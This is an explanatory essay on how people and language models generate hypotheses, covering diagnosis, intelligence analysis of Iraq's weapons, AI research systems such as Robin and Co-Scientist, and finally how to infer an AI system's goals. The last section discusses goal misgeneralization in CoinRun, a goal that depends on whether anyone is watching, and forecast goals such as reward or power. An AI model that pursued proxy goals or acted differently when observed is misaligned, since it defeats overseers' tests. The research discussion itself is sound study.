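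A confident list of possible diagnoses can also lead a doctor to settle on one too early. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) let 44 doctors consult a model's advice on six cases. Half of the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others, although all 44 had been trained to use AI critically.

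### What medicine has that other fields lack

Medicine suits this kind of aid because most diseases are already catalogued, so a program can search them and a checklist can list the most likely ones. Tests, operations and autopsies also often reveal the correct diagnosis, so researchers can score a list against it and doctors can learn from their mistakes. Even so, *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports that major diagnostic errors turn up in about 8 to 23 per cent of autopsies.

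A list of known diseases does not help when the patient's disease is missing from it. In June 1981, doctors in Los Angeles reported that five young men had a rare pneumonia that normally affects only people with badly weakened immune systems. The doctors could have found the pneumonia in a textbook, but not the underlying disease, now called AIDS. They suggested a failure of cellular immunity linked to a shared exposure. This was the right kind of hypothesis, and researchers in Paris isolated the virus two years later.

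## Listing more hypotheses in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts, who advise governments on what other states and groups are doing, have no catalogue of possible explanations like the doctor's catalogue of diseases, and the people they study often try to mislead them. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such stockpiles or programme.

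The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) explains that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had secretly ordered the destruction of his undeclared weapons in 1991 because he feared that United Nations inspectors would find them and wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions. Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. Saddam also did not want Iran to know how weak he was, so Iraq obstructed the inspectors even when it had nothing to hide. His senior generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons.

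In 12 years the agencies produced no analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, nor did they consider that he might be bluffing. One estimate, from 1993, explicitly assumed that he would not fully comply with the UN's demands. The official responsible for analysis of the region told the commission that it would have been very difficult to publish the idea even as a "red-team" exercise, in which analysts deliberately argue an unorthodox case.

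The commissioners knew the answer when they judged the analysts, and hindsight makes reasoning look worse than it was. But they did not need hindsight to see that no such analysis had been done. They granted that considering the possibility would probably not have led analysts to the right conclusion, because Saddam behaved like someone with weapons to hide, but they thought it would at least have warned policymakers that the matter was open.

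Iraq's government kept saying in public that the weapons were gone, so this possibility was not an unconceived alternative in Stanford's sense. Analysts had heard the claim many times without treating it as a hypothesis. To take it seriously, they also needed to explain why Saddam Hussein would obstruct inspectors if he had no weapons, and nobody had worked out an explanation.

### Heuer's eight steps

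Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, had already devised a procedure to stop analysts settling on the first satisfactory answer, the habit that doctors call premature closure. It appears in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst should:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with the help of colleagues who have different perspectives.
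2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or combine hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to distinguish them.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove that hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
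6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are.
8. Say which future events would change the conclusion.

Heuer considers the third step the most important because it shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning which evidence fits some hypotheses better than others. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Much of the evidence for a favourite hypothesis turns out to fit its rivals equally well.

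A simplified table for Iraq, with hypotheses and ratings chosen here for illustration, shows how much this depends on the first step:

| Evidence | Iraq has weapons and hides them | Iraq has disarmed and wants to prove it | Iraq has disarmed but hides its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq says that it has no weapons | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Inspectors find no conclusive proof of weapons | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
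| Iraq obstructs the inspectors | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

An analyst who lists only the first two hypotheses will conclude that Iraq has weapons, because the obstruction counts against the only alternative. If the analyst adds the third, the same evidence becomes inconclusive. An analyst using this procedure can therefore recognize weak evidence only if someone has thought of the hypothesis that makes it weak.

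Heuer says less about how to find hypotheses than about what to do with them, even though he cites research by the psychologist Charles Gettys showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. His one technique for finding them is to have analysts of different backgrounds brainstorm together. He also advises analysts to hear every idea before judging any, to group hypotheses if there are more than seven, and to keep those that are merely unproven. An enemy's deception, for example, will leave little evidence if it works.

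An earlier chapter of the book, which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published, names three strategies for generating and evaluating hypotheses: applying a theory, comparing the case with similar ones, and situational logic, which means working out causes and consequences from the details of the case. These strategies are useful, but they describe only broadly how analysts think and include no check on whether the resulting list of hypotheses is complete.

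Heuer is too confident about the first step of his procedure when he discusses India's 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised American intelligence. He writes that analysts who followed the procedure would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and concealing its preparations. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that analysts will list a particular hypothesis, even though deception is an obvious possibility to anyone who has read his chapter.

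### Techniques for making the list

Other handbooks give more help with the first step. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) has a section on generating hypotheses. Oddly, the section uses a passage from Wikipedia to define abduction as inference to the best explanation, and mentions generating hypotheses only as a less common sense of the word. The primer also quotes the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who warned in the 1890s that people grow attached to a single explanation as parents do to a child, and advised working with several at once.

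The primer starts with the wording of the question. One of its examples of a bad question is "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", which assumes that the weapons exist. The primer suggests broadening the question, narrowing it, reversing it, or asking "why?" repeatedly. Asking whether Iraq had weapons, and why it might want others to think so, would have brought the analysts closer to the hypothesis they missed.

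For structured brainstorming, the primer recommends five to seven people with varied experience and a trained facilitator. Everyone writes down at least one idea before discussion starts. The group then produces as many ideas as it can in three sessions, the first lasting 45 to 60 minutes, and nobody may criticise. The members then group the ideas by theme, set aside those that don't fit, and choose which themes or stray ideas deserve more attention.

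Having analysts write down their hypotheses alone before discussing them is a sensible precaution. In 1958 Donald Taylor and colleagues at Yale compared groups of four who brainstormed aloud with sets of four people who worked alone and pooled their ideas. After duplicates were removed, the people working alone had nearly twice as many ideas. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe later traced most of the groups' loss to members having to take turns speaking. These experiments tested how people generate ideas for practical problems, not explanations for evidence.

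**Permuting who, what and why.** Heuer and Randolph Pherson describe this method in their handbook of structured techniques. The analyst breaks a leading hypothesis into components, lists alternatives for each, writes out every combination, and discards those that make no sense. Suppose that a city loses its electricity and the police suspect a criminal gang of hacking the power company for money. The alternatives might be:

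- Who: a criminal gang, a foreign government, or a dismissed employee.
- How: by hacking the controls or by damaging equipment.
- Why: for money, for political pressure, or for revenge.

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 hypotheses. The analyst might discard a government acting for money, a gang seeking political pressure, and a gang seeking revenge. Each can happen in two ways, so this removes 6 hypotheses and leaves 12. The analyst then scores these for credibility and enters the best in Heuer's table.

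The method makes people consider combinations they would not otherwise think of, such as an employee who damages equipment to extort money. But discarding a combination is risky, because a gang might seek political pressure if a government had hired it. In all 18 hypotheses, somebody caused the blackout on purpose, so the list leaves out a worn-out transformer. Like DENDRAL's list of molecules, it is complete only relative to its components. Adding one alternative to each component would raise the count to 4 × 3 × 4 = 48, too many to examine carefully.

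*Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)*, a wiki summary of a textbook by Sarah Beebe and Pherson, describes a closely related technique called morphological analysis. The analyst defines the dimensions of the problem, such as the group, its activity, its method and the impact, and combines them into scenarios.

**Crossing two drivers.** In this technique the analyst picks the two forces that seem to matter most, takes the extremes of each, and writes a hypothesis for each of the four combinations. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, which the US government issued in 2009, includes a version for imagining alternative futures. Applied to Iraq, it might have produced this grid:

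| | Saddam wants others to believe he has weapons | Saddam wants others to believe he has none |
|---|---|---|
| **He has weapons** | He hints at them to deter attack | He hides them |
| **He has no weapons** | He bluffs | He helps the inspectors to prove it |

The grid now produces the bluff hypothesis without anyone needing inspiration. However, these drivers were easy to choose because we know the answer. Analysts who assumed Saddam had weapons would not have included whether he had them as one of the two questions. The grid is also too coarse, since he wanted the UN to believe one thing and Iran another.

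In **"what if" analysis**, the analyst supposes that an unlikely event has already happened and explains how it came about. In 2002 an analyst might have supposed that inspectors had searched all of Iraq and shown that it had no weapons of mass destruction, then asked why Saddam had obstructed them. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people explained an event more fully when told that it had definitely happened than when it was uncertain. This supports the technique, though the analyst must still choose which unlikely event to suppose.

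### What the tests measured

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the few tests of Heuer's procedure on working analysts. The researchers randomly divided 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation into two equal groups and trained one group in the procedure for half a day. All 50 then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers gave them the size of each tribe and 12 pieces of evidence, such as the man's language, with the percentage of each tribe that each piece fitted. By Bayes' theorem, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 per cent.

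That tribe was chosen by 36 per cent of the trained analysts and 33 per cent of the untrained ones, where random choice would give 25 per cent. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones, perhaps because Heuer's steps don't mention such background frequencies. Only five of the trained analysts followed his rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tested the procedure as analysts actually use it, which may not be how he intended.

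Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave and found the trained group slightly less accurate. Their result comes from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. Independent evidence comes from Karvetski and Mandel (2020), *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, in which 227 participants judged two given hypotheses in six cases where the evidence varied in reliability. Heuer's procedure gave no advantage.

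All these experiments tested only how people evaluate hypotheses, because the researchers supplied them. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) also supplied the hypotheses in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, where they studied whether the way Heuer's table arranges information reduces people's bias towards a favoured hypothesis.

Dhami and colleagues describe two studies, from 2012 and 2013, in which Kretz and colleagues counted the hypotheses people produced. The 27 participants were junior engineers without analytic experience, who used either Heuer's procedure or one of two other techniques. Those who used Heuer's procedure did not consistently produce more hypotheses than the others. The sample was too small for a reliable comparison, and some people in the other groups may have already known his procedure. Counting hypotheses also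 does not show whether the correct one was among them.

The permutation method, the grid and "what if" analysis may therefore be better than Heuer's first step, but there is little direct evidence either way. Reviewers at RAND, an American research institute, found that the intelligence agencies had made little effort to check whether structured techniques improve their analysis. A useful test would give analysts past cases with known answers and compare how often they list the right answer with each technique.

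### A car that will not start

Analysts who can't be sure their list of hypotheses is complete could still allow for ones it might be missing. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people do this. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways a system can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

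Other participants saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by as much as the first group had given to the missing branches:

| Tree shown | What "all other problems" should receive | What participants gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | | 7.8 |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 46.8 | 14.0 |
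| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 61.1 | 22.7 |

In the first shortened tree, the missing branches accounted for 39 failures in 100, but participants added only about 6 to "all other problems". They spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the gaps, although they did better than the other participants. Asking people to think about what was missing helped only partly.

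Edward Hirt and John Castellan objected in 1988 that some participants may have moved the missing causes to other branches for good reason. A flat battery, for example, could count as a fault in the starting system. This probably explains part of the result, since the branches overlap.

The objection is weaker where the possibilities are separate diseases. In 1995 Donald Redelmeier and colleagues asked doctors to judge possible diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50 per cent. Another group's list named three more diseases before "none of the above". Those three and "none of the above" together received 69 per cent, although they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had proposed a general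 explanation in 1994: people judge the probability of a description, and a description that lists the possibilities it covers brings more of them to mind. Mandel and colleagues found this effect among their intelligence analysts too, whether or not the analysts had learned Heuer's procedure.

People also overrate lists they make themselves. In 1982 Thomas Mehle asked experts and novices to think of possible causes of a car's malfunction. Both groups produced incomplete lists and were too confident that they were complete.

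The person with a puddle on the kitchen floor gave a probability of 0.1 to "none of these". These experiments suggest that such figures are usually too low, and if so, people put too much belief in the listed hypotheses. Heuer's table cannot correct this by itself. An analyst could add a column for "something else", but no evidence would count against it, because it predicts nothing in particular. Heuer's rule is to prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, so no other column could beat "something else". The analyst has to estimate the chance that the list is incomplete separately, for example from how often earlier lists in similar cases left out the answer.

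## Language models as generators of hypotheses

An analyst who wants a longer list of hypotheses can now also ask a language model for one. Lindsay and colleagues thought that searching for hypotheses by generating sentences would not be useful, because there are far too many possible sentences. Training removes much of this difficulty by making some continuations of a text far more probable than others, so most of what the model writes makes sense and bears on the question. The analyst does not have to supply a vocabulary of bonds or genes first. But nobody can prove that the model's list is complete, whereas the DENDRAL group proved that theirs was.

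### From a prompt to a ranked list

Most systems work in four steps:

1. The researcher writes a prompt containing the question, any data and any constraints. The system may also search the literature and add what it finds.
2. The system runs the prompt many times. The model chooses each word partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. The system prompts the model again to criticise the answers, compare them and rewrite the best ones.
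4. Researchers test the hypotheses at the top of the list.

If each answer from a language model independently has a probability p of containing the right hypothesis, the probability that at least one of n answers contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, 100 answers will include it about 63 per cent of the time, and 500 answers more than 99 per cent of the time. If p is one in a million, even 4,000 answers will almost always miss it.

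Repeating a prompt mostly yields ideas the model was already likely to write. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics in language technology, and only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates. To reach less likely ideas, a system has to change the prompt, for example by listing the hypotheses it already has and asking for directions they do not cover.

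### A drug for dry macular degeneration

Robin, a system from the American research organisation FutureHouse, went through all four steps. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe giving it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys sight by damaging the retina.

Robin wrote general questions about the disease, answered them from 151 papers, and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it. For each mechanism it described a laboratory test, and a language model compared the descriptions in pairs to rank them. The top-ranked proposal was to help the cells that support the retina engulf and clear away debris (phagocytosis). Robin then reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might do this, wrote a report on each, and ranked them in the same way.

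The researchers tested the top five by measuring how many fluorescent beads the cells engulfed. One of these drugs, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts of such data have to decide which cells to count, and their choices can change the result. Both increases were measured only in cells in a dish. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version published in *Nature* added tests in human cells taken directly from tissue.

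Ghareeb and colleagues say that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, but that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. When they traced the idea, they found only one paper in Robin's search showing that Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells engulf more. Other papers showed that phagocytosis is poor in patients with the disease. Robin connected the two findings, much as Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

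Some people on social media called the result obvious in retrospect, and Andrew White, one of the researchers, took this as a sign that they believed it. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the group agreed that it was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a move by a Go program that astonished experts in 2016.

### Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) describes a system that puts more effort into criticism. One component reviews each hypothesis, first without searching the literature and then after searching it. It also splits each hypothesis into its assumptions and checks them separately, as Peirce recommended. Another holds debates between pairs of hypotheses and picks the winner of each. Others group similar hypotheses, combine or simplify the best ones, and add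 recurring criticisms to later prompts.

The debates produce Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so one rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. On 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system worked. But a language model judged the debates, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses appealed more to that judge.

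Laboratory tests are better evidence. Google's researchers had the system search 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer, a total of 78,200 pairs. They later asked it for drugs that might be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate project in which researchers asked the system which regulators of gene activity to block to reduce scarring of the liver. One of the researchers chose two other regulators from the literature for comparison.

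| Task | Who proposed | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, earlier evidence allowed | Co-Scientist, with oncologists choosing from its top 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | Co-Scientist, with experts choosing from its list | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for liver scarring | Co-Scientist | 3 | 2 |
| Targets for liver scarring | A scientist | 2 | 0 |

KIRA6, the leukaemia drug in the second row, worked at a concentration of 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line, compared with 180 in a control line without leukaemia. But in two of the other three leukaemia lines it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, more than it took to harm the control cells. Co-Scientist itself rated the idea only moderately novel, since others had already tried to treat leukaemia by targeting the same protein with different drugs.

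The liver experiment is a rare direct comparison between Co-Scientist's choices and a human's, but it tested only five targets. If two of the five were going to work regardless of who chose them, there was a 30% chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three.

### Choosing an explanation and proposing one

Most tests of abduction in language models leave out hypothesis generation. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, reviewed more than 60 papers and separated generating hypotheses from selecting among them. The most common kind of benchmark supplies the candidates and asks the model to choose. Researchers have called both tasks abduction, which may be why one earlier survey rated abduction the easiest kind of reasoning for language models while another study found that models struggled with it.

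*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose between explanations, using a version of Peirce's bean example. In half of its 216 problems, neither of the two explanations was good. Suppose that all white things were in the bag, and that some balls are white. It follows that those balls were in the bag, but this does not explain why they are white. Without worked examples, GPT-4 got all 108 of these problems wrong because it always chose one of the explanations instead of rejecting both. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is historical, but few benchmarks offer "neither" as an answer.

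Hypotheses proposed by a model are hard to grade because a benchmark that compares them with a reference answer will mark down a good hypothesis that its designers did not think of. One solution is to build an artificial world in which the designers know every fact. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind by Sun and Saparov, which rewards hypotheses that are both correct and simple. Models did reasonably well in simple worlds but much worse in more complex ones. Another solution is to score hypotheses for consistency, generality and variety without a reference answer, but false hypotheses can have all three qualities.

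### Are the proposals new, and are they any good?

For real research questions, people usually have to judge novelty by reading. In an evaluation of Co-Scientist, experts rated the outputs of four AI systems on 11 open biomedical problems without knowing which system had produced each output. A proposal scored high for novelty if, as far as the expert knew, nobody had published it in any form. Co-Scientist averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, the highest scores of the four. Its average rank in the experts' order of preference was 2.36, only slightly better than the four-system average of 2.5.

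The experts also wrote down their own best guesses, but these entered only the automated tournament. So Gottweis and colleagues' claim that Co-Scientist surpassed human experts relies on a language model's judgement.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared research ideas from people with ideas from a language model. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal, and 79 reviewed proposals from both sources without knowing which was which. The reviewers, who could search online for similar work, gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones. The human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, 6.61 against 6.34, but that difference could be due to chance. Sood and colleagues point to faults that the study found in the model's ideas, such as unrealistic assumptions and comparisons with the wrong existing methods.

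Faults in a language model's ideas matter more once somebody tries to carry them out. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea from either a model or a human, and other researchers then reviewed the results blind. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, including scores for novelty. A reader can easily think an idea is new when others have already thought of it but not tried it because it won't work.

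### Inventing a method and inventing a proof

The research group Epoch AI directly tested whether models can invent in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It found that models given large budgets did not invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently devised.

By contrast, AI has had a success in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problems exactly. Aaronson reports a specialist's judgement that the proof uses a completely new construction.

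That is more than recombining what people have written. Part of the difference between the two cases may be that proofs are easier to check. A computer can check a proof in the formal language Lean without running any experiment, so a system can discard enormous numbers of failed attempts. Testing a new training method requires an experiment, and the result may be noisy.

### Whose hypothesis was it?

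Even when a hypothesis is new and good, it can be hard to tell who thought of it. A 2026 dispute concerned a discovery resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Anthropic announced its biology laboratory had used AI agents to find an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen doubted that the AI had done this independently. The expert said the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Anthropic's model, Claude, and that the new finding matched the team's work.

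The idea behind Anthropic's result could have come from several sources. The agents might have found the pattern independently, since it was present in the viruses' DNA. The model might have learned of it in training. Or people who already suspected something might have pointed the agents in the right direction. The finished hypothesis looks the same in every case, so an outsider would need the prompts, the agents' records and a list of what the model had trained on to decide between these possibilities.

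Co-Scientist's most striking success raises a similar question. Biologists at Imperial College London had discovered, but not published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails, which they take from viruses that infect bacteria. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the pieces can use tails from many different viruses, as the biologists had found. It had predicted an unpublished result, but a 2023 paper by the same group had already shown that the pieces take tails from viruses. The group's leader, José Penadés, told *New Scientist* that everything had been published, in different bits, before the system put it together.

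Connecting published findings is still hypothesis generation, and Grijns also worked largely from known experiments. The cases differ in how much of the search remained, which an evaluator can estimate only by knowing what information the system had.

### Does abduction need a body?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy argued that language models cannot generate fundamentally new scientific premises, however much text they learn from. His example was Einstein, who described reaching a theory's axioms by a "jump" from experience, with no logical path leading to them. Newton's physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began to work on gravity, so Zahavy thinks the new theory came from imagining what a person in a falling lift would feel, rather than from summarising data. He argued that only someone with experience of a body could imagine this, and language models have none. He proposed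 giving them simulated worlds in which they can act.

The argument draws on Magnani's manipulative abduction, which is thinking by handling things. But one of his examples is a geometer who adds a line to a drawing of a triangle, and a program can do that too.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, builds a reply on cases like this. He grants that bodily experience can lead to hypotheses and denies only that every scientific abduction requires it. His exception is identity abduction, the hypothesis that two structures from different fields are really the same. Someone can reach it by redrawing or rewriting a problem until the shared structure shows. Farmer sets four conditions, so that critics can check a claimed case:

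1. Nothing in the prompt supplied the correspondence.
2. The hypothesis states exactly which object in one field matches which in the other.
3. It has at least one consequence that others can verify.
4. The verification came after the hypothesis.

Farmer's one documented case began with a figure from a theory about the lasting distortion that gravitational waves leave behind. A language model that can also read images proposed that the figure's mathematics was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map matter from the distorted shapes of galaxies, and then verified this. As Farmer says, one instance is enough to refute a claim that this can never happen, but only if it meets the first condition. The model's training text may have contained hints even if the prompt did not. Farmer proposes a benchmark with decoys, independent checking and versions that omit the picture or the text, which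 would show what the model relied on.

Farmer also concedes that people with bodies created the diagrams and notation that the model uses. He says that if Zahavy means only that, the two do not disagree, because language models already learn from what those people made.

Balani and Panda accept that a body is unnecessary but think it matters that language models face no consequences for being wrong. Their example is Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a constant. On their account, classical physics predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy, and Planck could not keep a theory that implied this. A language model is under no such pressure, because its internal settings stay fixed while it answers. As evidence they cite tests in which accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent as causal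 problems became harder, while the spread of the model's answers hardly changed.

The history does not fit this account well. Balani and Panda say that Planck had no dataset to summarise, but physicists in Berlin had measured the radiation. In October 1900 their results at long wavelengths contradicted the formula he had been defending. He found a new formula that fitted the measurements, and only afterwards looked for assumptions from which it would follow. The prediction of infinite energy played little part. Planck's case still counts against the claim that a body is needed, since he worked with equations, but it does not show that the consequences of error drove him.

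A system can also respond to error without changing its underlying model. Robin's second list of drugs depended on which drugs in the first had worked, because the next prompt included the results. It is unclear whether such feedback would ever lead a system to give up a basic assumption, as Planck did. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) suggests testing this with problems where a program can compute the obvious answer and the designers can prove that answer wrong.

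Luciano Floridi and colleagues raise a different doubt, which Balani and Panda summarise. A model that has learned from millions of human explanations can write something that looks like the result of abduction without having done the reasoning. This matters if the question is whether the model thinks. A researcher who only wants the right hypothesis to be on the list of candidates can use it wherever it came from, but should expect less help on subjects that people have rarely written explanations about.

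## Generating hypotheses about the goals of an AI system

Few people have had to explain an AI system's goals, so there is little earlier work to draw on. A video game experiment several years ago shows how easily several hypotheses about a system's goals can fit the same behaviour.

### Three goals for one agent

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program, called an agent, to choose the character's moves. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward, and only the coin gave a reward. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

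The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. At least three goals would produce this behaviour, and they make different predictions only in conditions that never occurred in training:

| Goal hypothesis | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin somewhere else | End wall that the character can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall |
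| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Walks on through the wall |

When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. This counted against the coin hypothesis but did not distinguish between the other two. The researchers then made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there.

Counting coins alone could have misled the researchers about the agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent did not seek out the coin after it was moved, but kept moving right, past it. The agent still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, which might suggest that its goal was the coin, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

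The original agent had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the end wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. The estimating part therefore behaved as if the wall mattered, while the part that chose moves went right, so no single goal described both, even in an agent this small.

Other games the researchers built suggest that one way to generate hypotheses about an agent's goal is to list whatever accompanied the reward in training. In one maze the reward was always in the top right corner, and the agent later went to that corner whether or not the reward was there. In another, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a third, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce. When keys became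 plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

The rule worked in these games because someone had noticed the place, the colour or the keys. Developers can also prevent a particular confusion, but they have to suspect it first. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere.

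### A list of 59,049 goals

An investigator who can list every candidate goal may need only a few tests to find the right one. Suppose a system collects objects, and each object has or lacks each of ten features, such as being yellow or standing next to a wall. A goal may require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, candidate goals. If each test halved the number of candidates, sixteen tests would single one out, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536.

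Tests that halve the list are hard to find at first. If the investigator offers an object with all ten features, only the 1,024 goals that forbid nothing would accept it, so a refusal rules out very little. Starting from an object that the system is known to collect is easier. For each feature, the goal must then either require the value that object has or ignore the feature, which leaves 1,024 candidates. The investigator changes one feature at a time, as when moving the coin. If the system still collects the object, the goal ignores that feature, and if not, the goal requires the original value. Ten tests are enough to identify the goal.

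Suppose the goal also depends on an eleventh feature, such as whether anyone is watching, that was the same in every test. The ten tests will still leave exactly one candidate, which will have predicted every result correctly. Repeating the tests would make the investigator more confident without revealing the missing feature. The list is complete only for hypotheses that can be described using its ten features, as DENDRAL's lists were complete only for structures that could be described using atoms and bonds.

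The rules for combining features matter as much as the features. Suppose the system collects anything that is either yellow or next to a wall. The investigator starts with a yellow object next to a wall and changes its colour, and the system still collects it. The investigator then restores the colour and moves the object away from the wall, and the system collects it again. The investigator will wrongly conclude that neither feature matters. The true goal is not among the 59,049, because each of those treats the features separately. Ten features allow 1,024 kinds of object, and the number of ways to sort these into wanted and unwanted is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits.

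Langosco and colleagues met the same limit when they defined the problem mathematically. Their method compares two explanations of a path through a game: that the system was pursuing some goal from a given set, or that it was following fixed moves with no goal. If a goal explains the path better, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each goal R in the set after the path τ:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

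They tried it on a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. A goal outside the set has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. On a grid, anyone can list every square, but the researchers admit that for larger problems it is generally hard to choose a useful set of goals and prior probabilities.

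### Lists of what a future system might want

Researchers have also tried to list the goals that much more capable systems might acquire. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, works through the stages by which a company would shape an imagined system called Agent-3, and finds a possible goal at each:

1. what the company's written specification asks for;
2. what the developers intend, where that differs from the specification;
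3. a distorted or partial version of either;
4. reward itself, or a high score on whatever training measures;
5. things that went along with reward in training, or that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power;
6. anything else.

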